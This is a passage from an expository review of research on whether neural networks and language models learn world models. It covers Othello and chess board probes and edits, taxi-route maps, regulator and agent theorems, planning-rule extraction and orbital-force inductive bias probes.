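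Most of this success didn't depend on the ring. Jerpelea trained another transformer on documents in which the direction changed just as often but could jump to any of the other seven. This transformer had no ring to learn, but on the original documents it still reached an R² of 0.41 and identified the active direction 52 per cent of the time. Recent words are good evidence of the current direction because each direction lasts for about 20 tokens. Knowing which directions tend to follow which explains only the difference between the two transformers' scores. They did equally well on the part of each document before the first change, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

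The first transformer did learn something about the ring, however. Jerpelea averaged its activity for each of the eight directions, again using only text from before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring direction couldn't affect the averages. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a ring, the true order fitted these averages best. The true order did not fit unusually well for the other transformer, or for one trained on text without any pushes.

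The text in this test was far closer to natural language than strings of A, B and C, and the hidden variable only slightly affected each word. But Jerpelea tested just one writing model and one ring, and didn't intervene on the transformer's activity to see whether its predictions depended on the states the regression found.

### How a language model revises its estimates

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) intervened on existing language models instead of training their own. They gave Meta's Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a bell curve. The model had to work out the curve's average and spread from the numbers. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number closely matched the true curve.

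The researchers then looked at the model's internal activity for lists with different averages and spreads. The activity moved along a smooth curve as the average rose from 300 to 700, and along another curve as the spread changed. Probes identified which of nine averages a list had with 87 per cent accuracy in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last.

To see how the model revised its estimates, the researchers changed the average from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predictions soon centred on 700, but they were spread much too widely at first, and the spread took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An observer who assumed that the whole list came from a single bell curve would have adapted far more slowly, and would still have estimated the average at only 336 after 100 of the new numbers.

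Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't behave like an ideal Bayesian observer who makes that assumption. The model may still be approximating Bayes' rule with a better assumption, since an observer who expected occasional changes would also adapt quickly. Consistent with this, when the researchers switched back and forth several times, the model responded faster to the later switches.

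They also changed the activity directly, moving it in a straight line from the activity for lists with an average of 300 towards the activity for an average of 700. Halfway along, the model's predictions centred on about 500, but their spread was far too large. When they moved the activity along the curve instead, the average changed and the spread stayed close to 100. The model's predictions therefore depend on these internal states, which a successful probe alone could not have shown.

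*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In a larger Llama model, the activity for the seven possible answers formed a loop in the order of the week. Moving the activity around the loop shifted the model's answer smoothly from one day to the next, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours. The pattern also held for months, letters and people's ages.

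In both studies, the researchers changed a quantity that the model needed for its next prediction. The evidence that a network tracks more than its next prediction requires comes mainly from the process with 36 belief states. Nobody has yet shown that the network trained on that process uses the information recovered by regression.

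## When do proofs guarantee a world model?

Experiments like these show what particular networks have learned. A proof could show that any sufficiently accurate predictor must have a world model. But different internal models can fit the same data equally well, and a proof would first have to account for this.

A staircase has a switch at the top, another at the bottom, and a light that is on exactly when the switches are in the same position. One network could record the positions of both switches, while another records the position of the top switch and whether the light is on. Either record determines the other, so the two networks can make identical predictions, and more data about the staircase would never distinguish them.

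*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) starts from a general version of this problem, for hidden variables that vary continuously. One can always convert such variables into independent ones that each follow a bell curve, rotate them by any angle and convert them back. The new variables explain the observed data exactly as well as the originals. Accuracy alone therefore can't pick out the true variables, and a proof needs some further assumption about the learner.

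### Storing the cases or storing the rule

The usual assumption is that the learner prefers simple models. The minimum description length principle, a rule for choosing between statistical models, makes this exact by counting bits:

total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data using the model

The second term is the model's total cross-entropy loss on the data, with logarithms to base 2. The best model has the smallest sum of the two terms.

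One example is the division problems modulo 97 that Sheppard and colleagues used in a grokking-style experiment. Each answer is one of 97 numbers, so storing it takes 6.6 bits. Suppose a program for doing the division takes 500 bits.

| Problems seen | Storing every answer | Storing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 330 bits | 500 bits |
| 4,656 | 30,730 bits | 500 bits |
| 4,656, including 47 misprinted answers | 30,730 bits | About 1,380 bits |

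From the 76th problem onwards, the rule is shorter than the full list of answers. In the last row, the rule needs a list of exceptions, at about 19 bits each, but the two together are still far shorter.

However, apart from the common penalty on large weights, training a network minimises only the second term. A network can reach a training loss near zero either by memorising all 4,656 answers or by learning to divide. Whether training finds the rule depends on the network's inductive bias. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that many kinds of network tend to learn simple functions.

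The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. The rule would take only a few bits in a programming language with a built-in command for division modulo 97, but would be much longer in a language without multiplication. For a network, the architecture serves as the language.

### Which hidden variables does a simple learner find?

Zhang and colleagues worked out what a learner with a perfect preference for simplicity would find. Their world consists of d hidden bits, each +1 or −1. The network's input is a scrambled version of these bits that still determines all of them. Each task is to compute a number that depends on the hidden bits.

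Any such task can be written as a sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. If +1 means "up" for a switch and "on" for the light, the staircase light equals the top switch times the bottom switch, so its degree is 2. The learner solves every task exactly and keeps the total degree of everything it computes as low as possible.

With only one task, working out the hidden variables first never lowers the total complexity, because the learner may have to compute things the task doesn't need. But several tasks can share that work. Zhang and colleagues proved that a shared representation is simpler overall once it reduces the tasks' combined degree by more than d², where d is the number of hidden bits. With ten hidden bits and a reduction of two degrees per task, 51 tasks are enough. Zhang and colleagues treat next-token prediction as many tasks performed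 at once, so the result might apply to language models.

This explains why a learner would form some shared representation, but not which one. On the staircase, the degrees are as follows.

| Question | Network that records both switches | Network that records the top switch and the light |
|---|---|---|
| Is the top switch up? | 1 | 1 |
| Is the bottom switch up? | 1 | 2 |
| Is the light on? | 2 | 1 |

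If all three questions are equally common, the networks tie. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that when tasks are drawn evenly from all possible tasks, every representation that keeps all the information is equally complex on average. The tie breaks if tasks that are simple in terms of the hidden bits come up even slightly more often. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution then recovers the hidden bits, though it may reorder them or swap +1 and −1.

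That conclusion is much stronger than Dalla Riva's, which allowed any relabelling of the codes, but it also needs stronger assumptions. The theorem requires the lowest possible degree, whereas gradient descent at best tends towards low degree. Some of the tasks must have a hidden bit as their answer, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that this condition is often unnecessary. The input must also determine the hidden variables, which it doesn't when, for example, the first half of a murder mystery leaves open who the killer is.

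The staircase shows another limit. If people asked about the light more often than about the bottom switch, then by the same theorem the learner would record the light. The learner records whichever variables make the common tasks simple, and these are the variables that produce the data only if people's questions happen to match them.

A learner that recovers the right variables can do better outside the training data. In one theorem, the training examples include only worlds where few of the hidden bits are −1. On some complex tasks, a learner without the shared representation gets every training example right but does worse across the full range of worlds than if it always answered zero. A learner with the representation makes no errors across that same range.

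Architecture matters because it affects which functions count as simple. The theorem still holds for an architecture that keeps the degrees of the basic products the same, but with some other architectures the simplest solution can be a scrambled version of the hidden bits. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks approximate a curve with straight pieces, so outside the training range they continue in a straight line while the true curve bends away. Replacing half the units with ones that square their input or leave it unchanged greatly improved predictions of polynomials outside the training range. The same change also helped a transformer predict thrown and colliding objects at unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although its training error was almost zero with or without the change.

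### What the good regulator theorem proves

Other proofs assume that a system succeeds at a task. The best known is by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by how low it keeps the entropy of the outcome.

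Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that, in the same state of the system, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing, in that state, the action whose outcome is more common overall. So the best regulator always produces the same outcome in a given state. If several actions lead to that outcome, using only one of them is simpler and works equally well. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes one fixed action in each state, and they call this mapping from states to actions a model.

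Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a fixed response to each state is poor evidence of a model, since the response could be the same in every state. If a boat stays steadiest when its crew drops anchor whatever the wind, then "drop anchor" counts as a model of the wind by Conant and Ashby's definition. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper the most misleading he had seen on a piece of mathematics. He points out that their proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't need to reconstruct it. Conant and Ashby accepted that some equally successful regulators aren't models, and called these unnecessarily complex.

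Later versions haven't removed the difficulty. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs that it updates, but they stress that these beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that definitions this permissive cover systems that use no internal model. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, returns to description length. The more a regulator shortens the shortest program that could produce the system's output, the more likely it is that the regulator and the world share information, though this isn't guaranteed.

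Wentworth's own fix adds a memory and a choice of games. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and only then learns which game it has to play. If two observations imply the same probabilities for the system's states, the same play is best in every game, so a regulator that stores as little as possible stores the same thing for both. If the probabilities differ, and the range of games is rich enough, the best play differs in at least one game, so the regulator has to store different things. The summary therefore matches the correct probabilities one to one, which makes it a real model, but this result depends on storage being scarce.

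### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind drop the assumption that memory is scarce and look only at behaviour. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and can always see the current one. Each action moves the environment to a new state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an approximation of these transition probabilities.

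The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, its chance of success is at least 90 per cent of the best possible.

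Suppose a sticky door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it, and a researcher wants to infer this number from the robot's choices. The researcher lets the robot choose between two goals, which are for the door to open at most r times in ten pushes or for it to open more than r times. The robot must signal its choice with its first move, for example by turning left or right. The researcher then repeats the test with different values of r.

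| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | A perfect robot chooses | A robot with δ = 0.5 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than r | More than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than r | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most r | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most r | At most r |

The perfect robot switches at 7, which places the door's probability between about 65 and 74 per cent. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point. The less competent robot can switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so its choices reveal less. The robot's first move is enough, so nobody has to watch it push the door.

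Richens and colleagues proved that the error in a transition probability P extracted in this way is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, an agent with a δ of 0.1 on goals of depth 50 gives an error of at most 0.10. With the same δ at depth 500, the error is at most 0.03. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success at depth 500, the error is still at most 0.09, so even a weak agent reveals an accurate model if it maintains that level of success on deep enough goals.

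The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of producing some result, the limit on the error for the first of these agents is about 0.007, or seven times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without knowing that the result is possible. Khetarpal and colleagues found in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) that agents competent at a narrower range of tasks also need to know less, and that the guarantee for them covers only the actions those tasks involve.

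Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the models extracted from them. Those models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

By contrast, an agent whose goals each depend only on the next state needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A robot choosing between pushing a door and kicking it will push whether the chances of success are 70 and 20 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues proved that useful limits on the transition probabilities cannot be derived from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind.

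An agent also need not contain a world model as a separate part for a researcher to extract one from its behaviour. The robot could simply have a list of answers for the door, with "more than r" for values of r up to 6 and "at most r" from 7. The method would recover a probability of about 70 per cent from that list, although the robot never represents that number or plans with it. Richens and colleagues accept this, and say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one. A competent agent must have the information somewhere, but it could be spread over thousands of separate habits.

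### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

The original theorem covers agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always achieve at least half the best possible success while revealing nothing. The limit on the error is also looser. For the door, with a δ of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, it is 0.11 instead of 0.07.

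Cifuentes also found that simpler questions can work better. For example, suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of tries, and a researcher asks a perfect robot to choose between making it open several times in a row and making it stay shut once. The robot chooses three openings (a 34 per cent chance) over one failure (30 per cent), but one failure over four openings (24 per cent). These two choices show that the door's chance of opening is between 68 and 72 per cent.

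His extension to agents that can't see the whole state is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states, and because there is no time limit, an agent can reach them by wandering at random, sometimes without knowing that it has succeeded. The agent shows all its knowledge in its first move, when it chooses the more likely goal. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same, an agent can then perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the underlying states.

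### From agents to predictors

A predictor's probabilities are easier to recover than an agent's, because a predictor outputs them directly. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that bets at even odds aren't enough to recover an agent's probabilities, since the agent should back the same outcome whether its chance is 60 or 90 per cent. Nayebi recovers them by having the agent choose between the same bet and lotteries with many different chances of winning. Training a predictor with cross-entropy loss makes this unnecessary, because the loss is lowest only when the stated probability is right.

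The result about immediate goals doesn't apply to a network that accurately predicts the next state of a fully visible environment from the current state and an action. Such a network is already a world model in the sense that Richens and colleagues use, even though it predicts only one step ahead.

But a language model's input is text, and most of the states that matter are hidden from it. An accurate next-token predictor contains a model of how text continues, but it may lack a good model of what the text describes. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that next-token prediction isn't designed to teach a system how an environment changes, but may do so anyway because training text describes so many events, actions and consequences. The agent theorems don't show that it must. A language model's loss depends only on the tokens it observes, and Cifuentes's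 result fails for goals of this kind.

Nayebi's theorem about memory comes closest to covering predictors. It concerns bets on future observations and assumes only that the system bets well on average, which suits a system trained to reduce its average loss. Its conclusion is much like Dalla Riva's. A system that bets well must remember two texts differently if they call for opposite bets, but it can ignore differences that don't affect any bet.

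A transformer can meet this requirement without working anything out in advance, because it stores different activations for different texts. Proofs that require more each add a condition. Wentworth's regulator has to store as little as possible, the NextLat theorem requires each summary to predict the next one, and Zhang and colleagues' learner has to find the simplest solution. Ordinary next-token training doesn't impose either of the first two conditions, and it only tends to favor simple solutions, so none of these proofs guarantees that a language model has a world model.

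## Do networks trained on game moves and routes learn the board and the map?

The proofs don't establish what ordinary next-token training produces, so researchers have looked for world models in networks trained on data from a known source. Board games suit this well because a list of moves doesn't include the board position, which determines what moves can come next. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed the approach, and the best-known results come from a simpler game, Othello.

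Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change several squares, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

### Reading the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves, each written as a square such as C5 or D6. The input didn't indicate that there was a board, or that C4 is next to C5. They trained one version on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

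On games outside the training data, the network trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01 per cent of the time. The error rate was 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million random games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

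They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. The table gives the lowest error rate of any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum) | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear (a small network) | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important control because a probe can recover part of the board even without training, using the information about the moves that the network's activity carries. The non-linear probe did much better on the trained networks, so training had made the board easier to recover.

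### Changing the board

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity and checked whether its predictions changed in the right way.

Suppose Black opens at C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. (Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns.) White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were still white, C6 would be illegal, and White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5. A researcher can give the network the same sequence of moves but adjust its activity until the probe's output for D5 is a white disc. If the network uses this internal board, its predictions should switch to the moves that would be legal with D5 white.

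Li and colleagues tried 1,000 edits that led to reachable positions and 1,000 that led to positions no legal game can produce, like the one above. They counted the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Measured against the new positions, the predictions before editing averaged 2.68 errors for reachable positions and 2.59 for impossible ones. The edits reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. Memory can't easily explain the success with impossible positions, since no training game contained one.

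This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone. After an edit, the internal board is wrong about the actual game, and the predictions follow the wrong board. The board therefore meets all three conditions for a representation: it carries information, the network uses it, and it can be wrong.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered that linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong variables. When the researchers trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Whether a disc is black depends both on whether it is "mine" and on whose turn it is, just as a staircase light depends on both of its two switches, and a linear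 probe's weighted sum can't combine two facts in that way.

Labeling pieces "mine" and "yours" also makes the prediction task simpler. A legal move always traps "yours" pieces between "mine" pieces, so one rule works for both players. This fits Zhang and colleagues' theory about which variables a simple learner records.

With this code, Nanda and colleagues could change a square by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity in each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

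In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent. It would have stayed below 0.2 per cent if each move had the one-move error rate.

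Yuan and Søgaard also found that different models' activity was similar after a linear transformation aligned it, with scores from 69 to 97 per cent. This is weak evidence that the models learned the board, because two networks that relied on the same shortcut would also have similar activity, and Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit the activity to test for this. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time.

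### A board built from local rules

A network can represent the board accurately without working it out the way a person would. A person updates the board after every move, but this network has only eight layers, too few for the 60 sequential updates a game can require. It finishes working out the board for one move in a late layer, so the earlier layers can't use that result to work out the board for the next move.

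Researchers who traced individual neurons in 2024 concluded that the network probably combines many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the internal board towards "yours" for B4, C4 and D4. This is a mistake if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. The neuron doesn't apply this rule anywhere else on the board.

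The same researchers found more than 600 neurons that each detected arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers usually made the corresponding move less likely and hardly affected the others. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also had a more general method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that many neurons follow compact logical rules and that intervening on them changes the predictions as expected, but that other parts of the computation are spread more widely across the network.

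Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network uses a shortcut late in the game. From about move 30, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. By then few squares are empty, and most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

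These local rules help build a board that the network then uses, unlike the heuristic in the murder mystery. A large collection of such rules can amount to a world model. But it may fail in an unusual position that none of them covers, whereas the actual rules of Othello apply in every position.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, examined how well the network follows those rules. Its top prediction is almost always legal, so they added up the probability it gave to illegal moves. The total generally rose during the game and reached 7.1 per cent at move 58. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and moves to occupied squares from moves that trap nothing.

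Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needed no labelled examples and relied only on how far the network's activity shifted from move to move. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They left causal tests for later work, so their results show that the activity carries information about legality, but not how the network uses it.

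### Is the chess board in use?

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found a representation of the board inside a model trained on real chess games, and confirmed it by editing that representation. The model also estimated the players' skill, which helps it predict moves because strong and weak players choose different ones. Adding a vector representing skill to the model's internal activations multiplied its win rate by up to 2.6.

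In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) gave chess models a harder test. They trained 24 models on random, computer or human games. A program then played White against each model, using only legal moves to try to provoke an illegal reply. Every model replied illegally at least once. The table gives the results for a model trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games.

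| How White chose its moves | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|
| The model's own top prediction, corrected if illegal | 17% |
| The move that made a probe's reading of the board least accurate | 54% |
| A random legal move | 67% |
| The move that made some illegal reply most likely | 97% |

If the model based its replies on the board that the probe reads, moves that cause errors in the probe should cause errors in the model too. In all 12 models trained on random games, these moves led to fewer illegal replies than random moves did. Training the model to both predict moves and report the board barely changed the result in the last row. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board found by the probe plays no causal role in most of their models.

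However, they probed only the last layer. The successful Othello edits also changed earlier layers, so a chess model could use a board representation in its middle layers and have a copy in the last layer that doesn't affect its predictions.

There is also evidence that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses more than heuristics. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network represents the best future moves and that its output depends on those representations in some positions. But Leela receives the board as its input, so this doesn't show whether a network can reconstruct a board from a list of moves.

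### A map of Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without keeping any record of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives the seven columns equal probability will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

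They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same situation. The distinction test checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are possible after only one of two histories that lead to different situations. A model allows a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent.

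Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north" or "east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and another from random routes. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one from which it could still reach the destination.

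| Test | Shortest routes | Varying traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction (share of distinguishing continuations recognised) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid journeys without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid journeys, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
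| Valid journeys, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid journeys, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on the shortest routes scores very well in the first two rows, and it found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time. But detours at one turn in ten made nearly all its journeys fail. A probe could usually recover the taxi's location from the network's activity, yet the network couldn't reliably continue from there.

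Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's journeys. Their program added a false street only when no real one could account for a journey. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct journeys at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these journeys was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random errors by a system with the right map. The false map summarizes the network's output, though, and nobody has shown that the network contains such a map.

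The compression test is very strict. A network fails it for a given situation if it allows even one of 30 sampled continuations after one history but not the other, and a change in one token's probability from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent is enough to cause this. A score of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of a network's routes are wrong. The detour results don't depend on any such threshold, so they are better evidence of a practical failure.

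Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in general-purpose language models of the time. They gave the models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating, but it scored only 21 per cent for compression because it often gave different answers about whether a new clue was possible after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open.

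### Why random data helps

To predict random routes, a network has to represent streets that the shortest routes seldom use. A network trained on the shortest routes can ignore those streets and still predict almost as well. We would expect this difference if the selection argument is right.

Scale alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the network trained on random routes and the one trained on the shortest routes, although the random-route network had about 40 times as much training data and about 17 times as many weights. The network trained on routes in varying traffic had as many weights as the random-route network and over a third as much data, but it did no better than the shortest-route network.

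Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello when they tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 98 per cent for compression and 100 per cent for distinction, while the one trained on championship games scored 0 and 27 per cent. With random detours at one move in ten, 97 per cent of the first network's games stayed legal, compared with 5 per cent of the championship network's.

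The championship network's low compression score may partly reflect a reasonable response to its data. Karvonen found in chess that earlier moves reveal how good the players are, so the best prediction of the next move can differ between two human games that have reached the same position. Illegal moves after a detour, however, are errors regardless of the players' skill.

The results for chess are more mixed. A model that Balogh and Jelasity trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11 per cent of its games against a White player that moved at random. The model trained on 10 million random games did so in 67 per cent. The model trained on human games may have done better because it beats a random opponent sooner, and so has fewer chances to make an illegal move.

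### From states to rules

The championship network learned a good deal about legal play. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) found that its next move in random games was legal 95 per cent of the time. This is compatible with its collapse under detours, because a system with a 5 per cent chance of error on each move would make 50 moves without a mistake only about 8 per cent of the time.

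Rohekar and colleagues asked whether the network tracked which moves made others possible. In Othello, for instance, a move may be legal only because an earlier one changed the colour of a disc. For each game, they used statistical tests to build a graph of causes from the last layer's attention, which controls how much information each token receives from earlier ones.

In both Othello and chess, the networks' moves were more often legal when the tests gave a clear graph. The last layer has eight parts, called attention heads, that pass information separately. Switching off the heads with the clearest graphs reduced legal play more than switching off the heads with the least clear graphs. These heads therefore matter for legal play, but the experiment doesn't show that the network uses the causes in the graph. The method also produces a separate graph for each game, so it can't show that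 the network has a general rule.

A general rule should keep working as sequences get longer. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) tested this with planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In these problems, an action is possible only when certain facts are true, and it changes which facts are true afterwards. To put block A on block B, a robot must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top of it. Afterwards, A is on B and the robot's hand is empty.

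The networks learned from sequences of actions alone to predict whether each action was possible. The training data included impossible actions labelled as such, which gave the networks more help than ordinary next-token training would. In most tasks, the training sequences had up to 50 actions and the test sequences up to 200. Two standard transformers got at least 99 per cent of the training sequences entirely right, but only 24 to 58 per cent of the test sequences.

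A third transformer, whose attention favoured the most recent relevant action, got at least 96 per cent of the test sequences right. This design suits the problem because whether B is clear depends only on the last action that affected it.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues then extracted explicit rules from all three. They had included test actions in the training data, each possible only if a particular fact was true. After every step, they checked which test actions a network predicted were possible, and so which facts its predictions implied were true. A separate program compared these facts before and after each action and used a majority vote to determine what the action required and changed.

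Using rules extracted from short sequences, an ordinary planning program solved at least 98 per cent of new problems, even when the rules came from the standard transformers. With rules extracted from those transformers' answers for long sequences, it solved at most 32 per cent, and almost none in most tasks. The standard transformers had tracked the state well enough over short sequences for the rules to be extracted, but they couldn't apply those rules over longer ones.

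## Do networks that predict well find the laws and causes?

A network can track a hidden situation without learning a rule that applies to new problems. Astronomy has an example of this difference. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later found a law of force that explains the ellipses and also covers tides and falling apples.

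Accurate predictions of orbits don't show whether a network has learned something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's law, or neither. So in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined how a trained network learns a new task from a few examples.

### What a network assumes about new problems

A handful of examples always fits many different rules, so a learner's guesses about other cases show which rules it prefers. Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it doesn't read a network's activity. In its simplest form it works like this:

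1. Train a network on a prediction task, and pick the hidden states that it ought to have learned.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Train a copy of the network further on 100 labelled examples. This extra training is called fine-tuning.
4. Record the copy's answers for inputs it hasn't seen labels for.
5. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

One of their tests uses a counter on a line with five positions. It starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. If the network thinks in terms of positions, it should give both sequences the same answer, whatever the labels are. The two measures are

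R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB measures whether the network respects the states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them. Both are needed, because a network that always outputs 1 respects every state but distinguishes none. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is a perfect score and 0 is an uninformative one.

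### Good orbits, bad forces

For the planetary test, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions as 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays put.

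The network still did badly on a version of the inductive bias probe for continuous quantities. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave the network 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. A simple program that saw the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well from the same number of examples.

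A larger test with 10,000 solar systems used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's answers. The search was run on five samples.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
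| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

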